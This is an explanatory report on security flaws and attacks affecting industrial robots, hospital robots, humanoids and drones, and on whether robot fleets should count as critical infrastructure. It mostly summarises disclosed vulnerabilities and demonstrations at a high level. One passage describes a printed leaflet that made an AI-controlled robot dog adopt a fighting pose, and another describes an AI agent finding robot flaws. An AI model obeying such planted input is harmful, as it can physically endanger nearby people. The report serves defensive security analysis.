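# Cyberattacks on robots, drones and connected vehicles, and whether robot fleets should count as critical infrastructure

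## How can a robot be attacked, and what counts as a documented attack?

Robots, drones and connected vehicles sense their surroundings, work out what to do and move. Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly behind fences. Newer machines vacuum floors, carry boxes, patrol sites and drive passengers, and most of them rely on remote computers. A maker or operator usually runs many of them as a fleet, a group of machines that share software and servers. A central fleet server monitors the machines, sends them commands and delivers over-the-air updates, which are new software sent over a network. A flaw in this system can stop or misdirect one machine or many at once.

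Critical infrastructure law covers organisations and functions whose failure would badly hurt society, such as power grids and hospitals, and requires their operators to protect their systems and report serious incidents. Whether a large robot fleet belongs in this category, under the EU's NIS2 Directive or US sector-specific rules, depends a good deal on what attackers could do to such a fleet and what they have done so far.

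### The path of a command

Suppose a warehouse employee uses a phone app to send a robot to fetch a crate. The fleet server checks the employee's account and sends the job over the internet and then over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. The robot's on-board computer turns the job into a route and the route into movements. Newer machines use an AI controller for part of this work, a learned model that turns instructions and sensor data into plans or movements. The result goes over the robot's internal network to the small computers that drive the motors. Readings from cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors come back over the same network, the robot corrects its movement, and a summary goes up to the server. *Robot Teardown* (2021), a study of industrial robots, describes the robot as "a network of networks", which gives an attacker many possible ways in.

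*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, separates the loop of sensing and moving, which runs on board, from the slower work of learning, monitoring and updates, which runs in the cloud. Walking and grasping loops often take less than ten milliseconds per cycle, so robots don't rely on a remote server to keep them balanced. An intruder on that server can send the robot to the wrong place or change its software, while an intruder on the on-board computer can interfere with its balance directly. An alarm that takes a few seconds is tolerable in an office network, but a robot will have fallen by then. The survey cites an experiment in which competing software repeatedly delayed the balance loop of a small research humanoid by millionths of a second, and the robot fell over.

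A machine's attack surface is every point where an outsider could send it data or commands, or read data from it. On the server side, these points are cloud accounts and the permissions behind them. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations with what appeared to be Energize Lab's whole active fleet.

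A robot's phone app, update service and wireless set-up can each give an attacker a way in. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, summarises tests on a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that a person wears). IOActive and its partner Alias Robotics found passwords and access keys in configuration files and mobile apps. The window cleaner would install new software without checking who had made it. Any device in range could connect to the exoskeleton over Bluetooth and send commands to its motors. Its maker, Hypershell, replied that it was not taking reports of vulnerabilities. Wireless set-up is a weak point in bigger machines too. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a way to take full control of a humanoid robot, starting over Bluetooth.

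The messages between a robot's parts are often its most vulnerable point. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, a set of open-source programs through which sensors, planners and motors exchange data. Under its common default settings, ROS does not check who is sending a message, which did little harm while robots stayed in laboratories. Surve and colleagues cite one group that found more than 100 ROS systems open to the public internet.

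An attacker can also feed a robot false sensor input without changing its software. In another experiment from the survey, small, well-timed errors in a four-legged robot's motion readings made it fall in 87% of trials. If an AI model controls the robot, printed text can also serve as false input. A June 2026 iThome article, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, describes a demonstration at a Taiwanese security conference in which an AI-controlled robot dog made a heart gesture when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers held a leaflet with bold words about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists.

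Attackers can also use a robot's physical ports. A robot in a hospital corridor isn't protected by a locked server room, and someone alone with it for a minute might use a maintenance port to replace software at a level that later checks miss. Flaws that require physical access make up a tiny part of the published record. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the first analysis of an open database, launched on 2 December 2026, of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. Some of that gap must come from how researchers work, since probing a network service is easier than taking a robot apart.

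### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety, which means that the machine must not hurt people, from security, which means that outsiders must not control it. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) quotes a definition in which safety concerns the damage a robot may do to its environment, while "security aims at ensuring that the environment does not disturb the robot operation".

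Robot makers have long fitted their machines with safety features: an emergency stop, a local function that brings the machine to a safe halt, and scanners that slow it when a person comes close. They design these against accidents such as a worn part, a broken cable or a worker in the wrong place. They usually estimate how likely it is that two or three such events will happen together, and accept the design if the probability is very small. That estimate doesn't hold for an attack, because an intruder can cause several of these events at once.

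An intruder may also be able to switch off a robot's safety protection. GCVE's public record *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) concerns an industrial controller from the manufacturer SICK. Anyone who knew its default password could disable its safety features, however well engineered those features were. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. An outsider could turn off the suction motors that hold the window-cleaning robot to the glass, causing it to fall.

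IOActive cites a real death to link robot hacking to physical harm. An industrial robot at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama restarted and killed a woman. No attacker was involved, but the firm argues that someone could cause the same movement on purpose. This is hard to dispute, since a motor moves the same way no matter who starts it. The death is evidence of the harm robots can do, but not of how often anyone will try to cause it.

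Security teams decide which flaws to repair first using CVSS, a general severity score that was designed for ordinary computers and suits robots poorly. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argue that it fails to capture how a robot interacts with the people and things around it. In 2018, IOActive helped develop a score for robots that adds physical safety and the setting in which the robot works.

### Four grades of evidence

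Headlines about "hacked robots" cover anything from a flaw listed in a vulnerability database to a robot that an attacker has used against its owner. It helps to sort these cases into four grades: disclosed flaws, demonstrations, incidents without malice and malicious incidents.

A disclosed flaw is a publicly reported weakness that an intruder could exploit, usually listed under a public identification number called a CVE. Researchers normally tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, which is 90 days for the database of Mayoral Vilches and colleagues. A recent example is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, published an advisory, summarised by Modern Robotics, on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Through one of them, anyone on the robot's internal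 Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Through another, an attacker on the local network could shut out the real operator. INCIBE reported no fix.

Counts of flaws are common because flaws are the easiest thing to count. The new database holds 255 records specific to robots, and its makers found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of them, compared with 90% for AI software. They judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stressed that this is their own analysis and that these are not proven attacks. The low share of fixes is the most useful of these figures, though a manufacturer can repair a flaw without telling anyone. The totals are less useful because they also depend on how hard researchers look. In the 2019 database, ABB accounted for 61 entries, more than all other manufacturers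 together, most likely because researchers had looked hardest at its robots. Searching has since become much easier. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that an AI agent, guided by people and given only each product's name and access to it, found 38 flaws in the three consumer robots above, 16 of them critical. A rise in the count over the next few years will therefore reflect easier searching as much as how secure the robots are.

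IOActive, Alias Robotics and VicOne all sell security services for robots, so they have a commercial interest in finding flaws and gain nothing by reporting that a robot was secure. VicOne also helped to build the new database, and its researchers organise the Robotic Hacking Village for the group that launched the database. These companies' findings can still be right, and makers have often confirmed such findings by repairing the flaw.

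In a demonstration, researchers go a step further and carry out the attack on equipment they own or are allowed to test. In 2018 IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with ransomware, software that disables a machine and demands payment to restore it. The robots stopped working normally and their factory reset no longer functioned. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible on a real machine, which a database entry may not. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues complain about "theoretical vulnerabilities" that nobody has reproduced. But a demonstration doesn't show whether an attacker without the researchers' time and access could do the same when an operator might notice.

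An incident affects machines in real use and need not involve an attacker. According to Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), empty Waymo robotaxis converged on an Atlanta neighbourhood in May 2026 and blocked its roads. Nobody was hurt, and nobody had programmed the cars to do it. Activant is an investment firm that presents robot security as an overlooked risk, so its account may be a little dramatic. Still, blocked roads stop residents from leaving whether the cause is a bug or a criminal, and incidents without malice are the best available evidence of how a whole fleet fails at once.

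A malicious incident requires both an attacker and a machine in real use, as when an army jams an enemy drone's radio link until it crashes. Theft from a robot company's office network is also malicious, but the machines keep working. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, reports that cyber-espionage has increasingly targeted the robotics industry and its suppliers. Such a thief might well learn of flaws that would make a later attack on the machines easier, but that attack would be a separate event and would need its own evidence.

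The number of robots a flaw exposes does not change the flaw's grade. One researcher could reach Energize Lab's 68,000 robots, but it would be wrong to report that all of them were attacked.

### Has anyone attacked a humanoid?

Almost no malicious incidents involving humanoid robots are on record, though humanoids get the most alarming coverage of any robot. In August 2025 Surve and colleagues wrote that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date". They had searched four academic databases, found 530 papers and kept 89, from which they drew 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers: physical hardware, sensing, data processing, internal messaging, decision-making, applications and interaction with people.

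They then turned the catalogue into a score. Each attack $i$ gets a likelihood $\lambda_i$ and an impact $\iota_i$, both between 0 and 1, and its severity is the product:

$$\omega_i = \lambda_i \times \iota_i$$

An impact of 0.8 means a risk to people or property, so such an attack with a likelihood of 0.5 would have a severity of 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). Attacks that cannot apply to a robot count as zero, and the robot's defences then improve its score. Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit scored between 39.9% and 79.5% on what the survey calls security maturity.

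Those decimals imply more precision than the scores have. If nobody has publicly attacked a humanoid, there is no history from which to estimate $\lambda_i$ for humanoids, so the number has to come from other machines and expert judgement. The list of attacks has the same weakness. Judging by the descriptions in the survey's table, only about six of the 39 rest on experiments with humanoids. The others come from drones, cars, factory arms, voice assistants and wireless chargers, with a remark that a humanoid might be vulnerable too. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) objected a month later that one cannot systematise knowledge that barely exists, and that good defences have historically come from studying real attacks. The objection seems right about the scores but matters less for the seven layers, which are a decent checklist of where to look.

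As of December 2026, the survey's finding appears to stand. In October, *Not an Accident* (2026) listed security problems in commercial humanoids, all of which came from research. Recorded Future (2026) warned in May that compromised humanoids could be used for industrial espionage or physical attacks, but this threat still appears hypothetical. The closest thing to violence was a demonstration in late 2025 in which, according to Activant Capital, a security team took over a humanoid on a stage in Shanghai and had it hit a mannequin over the head.

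In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026). AsiaOne's *Police seize robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that police suspect the robot's owner and another young man were controlling it. If so, no outsider broke in, and better passwords would have made no difference.

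The lack of documented attacks on humanoid robots does not necessarily mean that they are secure. Few humanoids work among the public yet, so attackers have had few targets and little to gain. Some attacks would also leave no visible sign, since a robot that secretly transmits its camera footage would keep moving as usual.

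## What has been done to industrial and hospital robots?

Factory robots are better evidence than humanoids of what attackers will do, because there are far more of them and criminals already attack factories. Researchers have taken full control of robot arms and changed how they move. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an outsider maliciously changing how an industrial or hospital robot moves. The big losses have come from attacks on factories' ordinary computers, which left the robots undamaged but idle.

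### The ABB arm

The most thorough demonstration of an attack on a factory robot dates from 2017. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes how the team took over an ABB IRB140, a caged, six-jointed arm that lifts up to 6 kg. Most of the team worked at the Politecnico di Milano, and one member also worked for the security company Trend Micro. The whole set-up cost about $75,000.

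A controller, which is a cabinet holding several computers, operates an arm like this. The main computer interprets the robot's program and plans its movements, and a second one drives the motors. Workers program or steer the arm with a handheld touchscreen called a teach pendant. The team found several ways to gain root access to the main computer over the network, which gave them full control of its operating system. The other parts accepted whatever the main computer sent them, so the team then controlled those too.

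Quarta and colleagues judged each attack by its effect on the robot's work, which is more useful than a list of software bugs. They set three requirements. Accuracy means the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable error. Safety means operators get correct information and can stop the machine quickly. Integrity means the robot doesn't damage itself. They then described five classes of attack.

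| Class of attack | What changes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | How closely the joints follow the planned path | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| Calibration tampering | Where the controller believes the joints are, so a motor may move unexpectedly | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| Production logic tampering | The program of work, so the robot may turn out faulty goods | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
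| Displayed state alteration | What the operator sees, such as "motors off" when they are on | Safety |
| Actual state alteration | The robot's real operating mode, without the operator's knowledge | Accuracy, safety, integrity |

To make the arm less accurate, they programmed it to move in a straight line and then slightly mistuned one joint. The tip strayed by less than 2 mm, which is enough to ruin some workpieces, and a slightly misplaced weld could weaken a car body. To make the robot unsafe, they changed the teach pendant's display to show the robot in manual mode with its motors off while it was actually in automatic mode with its motors on.

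For the attack on integrity, the team prepared settings that would drive the arm's joints past their physical limits, but did not run them. They showed the settings to the technician who normally ran the arm, and he confirmed that they would be destructive. His prediction is decent evidence, but weaker than a demonstration would have been. The 2 mm error is probably more worrying anyway, since a factory would notice a wrecked arm within seconds but might attribute a slightly crooked weld to wear.

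ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated all of them, and published an advisory before the study came out. Some flaws were hard to remove completely because they were part of how the controller starts up. ABB said the poor protection of stored passwords was intended, because the login system was meant more to prevent workers' mistakes than to keep intruders out. This reasoning treats a security problem as a safety one. Quarta and colleagues found the same gap in the robot safety standards of the time, none of which explicitly addressed the possibility of an attacker.

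A patch also helps only if the owner installs it. Factories put off patching because an update may stop production or introduce new bugs, and a robot arm stays in service far longer than an office computer.

The team also sent a survey to 50 robotics specialists and received 20 answers. More than half of the respondents did not consider cyberattacks on robots a realistic threat. About 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet, 28% did not enforce access rules on their controllers and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. These figures are shaky because most respondents were academics and some must have skipped questions, since neither 28% nor 76% of 20 is a whole number. Quarta and colleagues asked for a larger survey.

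### Twenty-eight robots, 83,673 routers

Maggi, Quarta and colleagues also wrote a longer report on the same research, *Rogue Robots*, for Trend Micro. Using search services that index scans of the whole internet, they found 28 exposed industrial robots: nine each from Fanuc and Yaskawa, five from ABB, four from Kawasaki and one from Mitsubishi. They also found 83,673 exposed industrial routers, which connect factory equipment to the internet so that technicians can maintain it remotely. Of these routers, 5,105 appeared to require no login.

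Exposed routers matter because many robot makers fit one to their machines as a "service box", and anyone who gets through it can reach the robot as if from inside the building. But industrial routers also connect a lot of equipment other than robots. In *Breaking the Laws of Robotics*, the slides for their conference talk, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues wrote "Unknown which routers are actually robot-connected". The figure for missing logins is also uncertain because, according to Trend Micro's *Industrial Router Risks in the Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*, it relied on text that the devices broadcast about themselves, and nobody tried to log in.

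Trend Micro itself blurred the distinction almost immediately. *Cyberattacks on Industrial Robots* (Nunnikhoven, 2017), a summary published under the company's name, stated that researchers had found more than 83,000 industrial *robots* exposed on the internet, about 3,000 times the number they had actually found.

Surely more than 28 robots were exposed, since the search covered only one type of service and the best-known makers. One of the speakers found ten more the day before the talk. No one could tell from these data whether there were a hundred robots behind the routers or ten thousand.

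The findings for research robots are similar. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), the source of the count of more than 100 open ROS systems, found 144 in its first scan, but only 19 looked like actual robots. Another 37 were simulations, and 37 were installations with nothing attached. Over 70% of the systems were at universities or research institutes. The researchers also found two of their own robots, an industrial-style Baxter and a drone, which they had not meant to put online. They confirmed the danger in one case by reading a robot's camera and moving the robot over the internet, with its owners' permission.

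Router makers told Trend Micro that customers often ignored updates. Some makers had started to put their routers behind a central management portal, which takes the devices off the public internet. Trend Micro called this a step forward but expected attackers to target the portal instead.

### Unsafe programs and collaborative arms

A fully patched controller can still run an unsafe program. Robot makers each have their own programming language, often decades old, and the engineers who write in them usually assume that no attacker can reach the machine. *Rogue Automation* (Maggi and Pogliani, 2020) examined the languages of eight makers: ABB, Comau, Denso, Fanuc, Kawasaki, Kuka, Mitsubishi and Universal Robots. Unlike a phone app, which needs permission to use the microphone or the network, a program that was allowed to run on these robots could generally use everything the language offered,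 including files and network connections.

The researchers checked 100 openly published robot programs and found that most had flaws that could let an attacker control or disrupt a robot's movements. The worst flaws were in demonstration code, so the result may be weak evidence about real production lines, although programmers do copy such examples. ABB removed one flawed program from its own app store, but a few hundred people had already downloaded it and it continued to circulate on a forum. The team also wrote a harmless self-copying program in one of the robot programming languages to prove that a robot worm was possible, though it could spread only under very specific conditions. Trend Micro was developing a scanner for unsafe robot programs, with a patent pending, so it had some reason to stress the problem.

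In one experiment, Maggi and Pogliani sent false positions to a robot arm whose safety system they had deliberately misconfigured. The arm hit an object and its gripper fell off. When the safety system was configured correctly, it stopped the arm every time.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then issued an alert, *Robot Motion Servers*. A motion server is a program on the robot's controller that accepts target positions from another computer. CISA warned that the flaw affected robots from many makers and that an attacker might steal data, stop the robot or partly control its movements. It added that the attacker would need network access and "extensive knowledge of industrial robotics". Its main advice was to isolate robots from other networks, if possible with a dedicated cable.

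IOActive studied collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a cage. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, the firm found nearly 50 flaws in robots from six makers in 2017. Its researchers combined six flaws in a Universal Robots arm to change the safety settings and disable emergency functions. Rethink Robotics, maker of the Baxter, had issued fixes that February, but Universal Robots had not fixed its flaws when IOActive published the details that summer. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* adds that IOActive never tested Rethink's fixes, and that a May update from Universal Robots left the flaws in place.

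The ransomware demonstration described earlier followed in March 2018. IOActive (2018) showed that an infected NAO could also swear at customers, display pornography or make violent movements, and estimated that repairs might take weeks. SoftBank had sold more than 30,000 NAO and Pepper robots. IOActive had told the company about the underlying flaws in January 2017 and knew of no fix 14 months later. GantNews' *Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (2018) reported that the attacker had to be on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot. It also said that the researchers had built the attack for NAO and only expected it to work on Pepper.

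In April 2026, IOActive found that robot makers had hardly changed. Four of the six makers had replied to its reports in 2017. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to repair. When IOActive tested three consumer robots in 2026, it again found missing logins and unprotected updates. It argued that the robots' main protection had been the skill needed to find such flaws, and that AI agents had removed that protection.

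The argument about skill is convincing, since an AI agent did much of the work in those tests. The claim that nothing else has improved is weaker, because the firm compared a mixed group of industrial and business robots from 2017 with three cheap consumer products. That comparison can't show whether factory arms have become more secure.

### Robots in corridors

Mobile robots that carry goods through warehouses and hospitals need a wireless network. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* lists ten flaws in robots from MiR, a Danish company whose machines work in factories, transport and healthcare around the world. Two were in Linux, the robots' underlying operating system, and already had identification numbers from 2017. The most serious came from leaving ROS in its default state, which exposed the robots' internal messages to wired and wireless connections.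 An outsider who reached those messages could take control of the robot.

GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) also lists robots from Enabled Robotics and from UVD Robots, whose machines disinfect hospital rooms with ultraviolet light, as affected by the flaw. A hospital might therefore own an affected robot without having bought anything from MiR.

After Alias Robotics found the flaws, MiR told its customers to install software version 2.10.2.1 or later and change the default passwords. MiR's *MSA-16* describes a later flaw, reported by Lockheed Martin's internal attack team in 2025, that allowed someone with a login to run their own commands on the robot's operating system. Version 3.0.0 fixed it. In 2026 MiR opened an investigation into new flaws in PHP, a programming language common on web servers, according to its *Security Advisories* page. The steady stream of advisories may only mean that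 MiR publishes flaws its competitors don't.

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and linen around hospitals. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes five flaws in their control server that exposed all the robots it managed. An attacker could have used the flaws to steer the robots remotely, take over their online console and read patients' medical records.

HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, told hospitals that the flaws affected all versions of Aethon's server software before version 24 and that the company had a plan to deal with them. HIPAA Journal reported that version 24 fixed them. It also passed on official advice to keep the server off the internet and away from business networks.

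Cynerio, which sells security to hospitals, was describing disclosed flaws rather than an incident when it said the worst case was a total disruption of critical care. That seems exaggerated, because nurses and porters can carry medicines by hand if the robots stop, though this would be harder in a hospital that has cut its portering staff. A robot blocking a lift or corridor during an emergency is easier to imagine.

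### What attacks on factories have cost

The worst recent factory stoppage began with an intrusion into the office network of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker. JLR discovered the intrusion at the end of August 2025 and shut down its own systems to contain it. Production stopped for about five weeks, until a phased restart in early October. Most commentators treat the case as ransomware, although JLR described it at the time only as a cyber incident.

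In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of large cyber events, put the damage to the UK economy from the attack on JLR at £1.9 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. JLR reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter, excluding lost profit on cars it did not build. The Centre warned that its estimate could rise if the attack had seriously affected the factories' control systems.

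No public account describes an attacker sending a command to one of JLR's robots. Stopping the robots didn't require it, because even undamaged robots in a car plant have no work without the ordinary business computers that schedule the car bodies, order the parts and register the finished vehicles.

Quarta and colleagues quote a Fanuc vice president who put the lost potential profit from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 per minute and $2 million per incident. The JLR loss estimate is more than a thousand times that earlier per-incident figure, although it covers a whole economy rather than one company.

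For a criminal who wants money, the office network is also the easier target. Maggi and Pogliani assumed that a serious attack on robots would take advanced skills and a practice laboratory costing between $20,000 and $250,000. A ransomware gang needs neither to attack an office network, and can use much the same tools on a carmaker as on a city council. This is probably the main reason criminals have left robots alone, and it has little to do with how well manufacturers protect them.

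Saboteurs have attacked other industrial machines. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Quarta and colleagues cite a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace. In the Triton attack, also known as Trisis, the attackers reached an industrial plant's safety system. None of these machines was a robot, but their owners, like robot owners, relied on specialised equipment and supposedly separate networks.

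Some attacks on robots may also have gone unnoticed, or gone unreported because the companies affected didn't want to publicize them.

### Cages, safety controllers and separate networks

Many engineers respond to the demonstrations that a hacked arm can't hurt anyone who stays out of its reach. This is a strong argument for traditional factory robots. The ABB arm worked inside a cage, and its emergency stop was wired to a safety board that users couldn't reprogram. The properly configured safety system in the 2020 experiment never failed. Separate networks also help, since an attacker must reach the robot's network to exploit any of these flaws.

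The reply addresses the risk of injury much better than the risk of financial loss. The motors stopped each time the safety system activated, so an attacker who kept triggering it could delay an assembly line without hurting anybody.

Cages don't protect workers who go inside to clear jams and adjust parts. These workers rely on the teach pendant to tell them that the motors are off, so the false display in the 2017 study could mislead them. In the survey, 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures, and about 30% found the standard ones too limiting. A service box can also undo the separation of networks without anyone noticing, because it is designed to let someone in from outside.

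Collaborative robots weaken the argument further. They have no cage, so people depend on limits to the arm's speed and force, and part of that protection may be in software. On ABB's two-armed YuMi, Quarta and colleagues found signs that software alone switched the robot between manual and automatic mode, where older controllers use a physical key. They inferred this from the robot's code, without a YuMi to test. IOActive's work on Universal Robots is stronger evidence, because its researchers changed the safety settings of a real arm. Collaborative robots tend to be smaller and weaker than caged ones, which limits the harm from a single blow, though a light arm can still cause serious injury if it is holding a sharp tool.

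Mobile robots work without a cage or a cable, sharing corridors with patients and visitors and relying on scanners and a safety controller to stop in time. MiR's robots used the SICK safety controller with the default password described earlier. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) warns that an attacker on the robot's internal network could use the password to disable the emergency stop. Since June 2020 MiR has shipped each robot with its own password, printed on a sheet of paper. No software update changes the password on older machines, so their owners have to change it themselves. MiR gives no figure for how many have.

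## What has been done to drones?

Drones have suffered far more real attacks than factory arms or hospital robots. Armies use them against each other, so someone nearly always wants to bring them down, and losing control for a minute can be enough to crash one. Most of the evidence is therefore military, and much of it comes from governments and armed groups that have reasons to exaggerate or deny attacks.

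### Position, radio link and software

Most drones depend on signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), to calculate where they are. They also depend on a radio link to receive the operator's commands and send back video and flight data. Finally, they depend on their own software to combine the position and commands with readings from other sensors and control the motors.

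Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with noise. If someone jams the link between a drone and its operator, the operator loses the video and the controls, and the drone does whatever its maker programmed, such as hovering, landing or flying home. If someone jams the satellite navigation signals, the drone has to rely on its other sensors, whose errors usually grow over time. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or forging messages, but it doesn't stop jamming, because jamming works without decoding the signal.

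Spoofing means sending a receiver counterfeit satellite navigation signals. If the receiver accepts them, it calculates the wrong position and the autopilot steers the wrong way, while the operator's screen may look normal. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) judged in *Drone Hack* that building a sophisticated spoofer was "orders of magnitude harder" than building a jammer.

An intruder who breaks into a drone's software doesn't need to interfere with its signals. With root access, the intruder could remove the drone's flight limits, copy its recordings or crash it, and any changes may remain after the intruder disconnects. A jammer affects only the drones within its range, but a software flaw exists in every drone that runs the same version of the software.

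### Intercepted video in Iraq

In December 2008 US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. US forces found more such files in July 2009, and the press reported this in December. The drones sent their video unencrypted, and the militants had recorded it with ordinary commercial software. One of the software's developers said he hadn't known that anyone could use it this way.

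AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) describes a case of malicious eavesdropping. The militants could watch the drones' video, which might warn a man that he was being followed, but AFP reported no evidence that they could control the drones or interfere with their flights.

The US government had known about the flaw since the 1990s but assumed its enemies wouldn't manage to exploit it. According to Federal News Network (2009), senior officers discussed in 2004 the danger that Russia or China might intercept drone video and doctor it, but the Pentagon didn't begin securing the signals until 2009. Doctored video would have been worse than stolen video because commanders might have acted on what it showed. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a security researcher suspected three reasons for the delay: video was hard to encrypt when the Predator drone was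 designed, distributing keys took work, and cost was a concern.

A defence official told reporters in December 2009 that the problem had been "taken care of". That may have been optimistic, because adding encryption to a ten-year-old system meant upgrading several parts of the link between the drones and the ground, and the official would not discuss the details.

### The drone that landed in Iran

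In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA had been flying. President Obama later asked for it back, so there is little doubt that Iran had it, but how it came down is disputed.

The most detailed version of Iran's account comes from one unnamed engineer quoted that month in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He claimed that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications, leaving it on autopilot, and then used false position signals to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said the drone had damaged its underside on landing because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

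Several Western experts found this plausible. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, said it was "certainly possible" to divert a drone in this way, though not easy. US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had acquired the aircraft in one piece.

The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2011) doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* and quoted an unnamed US official who called the claim "ludicrous". Shepard and colleagues argued more persuasively that a CIA drone should have been navigating by encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts have suggested that the drone might have switched to civilian signals if someone jammed the military ones, but this is a guess about secret software. American engineers have also argued that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's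 own movements and needs no outside signal.

Iran may well have disrupted the drone's link, but the evidence that it guided the landing is weak. Although the drone was in good condition, one that lost its link and came down by itself might look much the same. The US has not published a cause or a fix.

### A helicopter in New Mexico

Six months later a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that false position signals could mislead a civilian drone. The US Department of Homeland Security invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the team targeted its own Hornet Mini, a small unmanned helicopter that costs about $80,000 and is used by police forces. While the helicopter hovered about 18 metres up, the team sent false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals made the helicopter appear to be climbing, so its autopilot corrected by dropping it towards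 the desert floor.

A safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter from drifting out of control. Shepard and colleagues wrote that making a drone crash this way was not difficult but that steering it precisely was. This also weakens Iran's account. The Texas team could see its own drone and knew exactly how it worked, yet it controlled the hovering helicopter only briefly. Bringing a stealth aircraft down gently on a chosen spot would be much harder. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) said the loss of the RQ-170 had underscored fears about spoofing "but not proven" them.

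Todd Humphreys, who led the team, testified to a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that July. He compared civilian GPS signals to Monopoly money, because they have a detailed design but no protection against forgery. He also said that an attacker could hijack a drone "from miles away", which his experiment had not shown. The team planned to test this on a moving drone from 10 kilometres the following year.

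The weakness lay in the satellite signal, so no drone maker could have fixed it with a simple patch. Humphreys said there was "no quick, easy, and cheap fix". His team wanted regulators to require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg), and satellites to add a digital signature that receivers could check. In 2012 the signature was several years away and had no dedicated funding.

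### Sixteen flaws in DJI drones

*Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of drone software. It puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the consumer drone market at 94%. The researchers found 16 flaws in four of the five DJI devices they tested. Some gave root access, and others crashed the software that keeps the drone in the air.

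An attacker could trigger 14 of the flaws remotely through the pilot's smartphone, and the team showed that this could make a drone fall out of the sky. But the attacker would first have to take over the phone or another device connected to the remote control, so radio equipment alone would not be enough. DJI rated the crash flaws as low or medium in severity. That seems lenient for a fault that can drop a drone weighing up to a kilogram on someone, and it is another sign that ordinary severity ratings are poorly suited to physical machines.

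The drone's owner is the person most likely to exploit several of the other flaws. DJI's software keeps drones away from airports and prisons, and each drone has a serial number that identifies it to the authorities. The team found that someone with enough access could get around the no-fly zones and change the serial number, which would be useful to a smuggler.

DJI drones also broadcast their own position and their pilot's, so that police and the operators of sensitive sites can find them. DJI had said it encrypted these broadcasts, but Schiller and colleagues showed that it didn't and that almost anyone nearby could read them. DJI then corrected its statement. Exposing the pilot's position could be fatal for a soldier flying a consumer drone. Encryption could not be a general solution, however, because new EU and US standards due in 2023 would require drones to broadcast the same kind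 of information openly. The team considered pilots' ability to switch off or falsify the position data a bigger problem for police.

DJI fixed all 16 flaws. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023) initially stated only that the company had taken steps towards fixing them, but the university corrected this the next day.

Cheaper drones may be less secure. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) cites earlier research that found unencrypted command channels and exposed video in drones from the budget brand Holy Stone.

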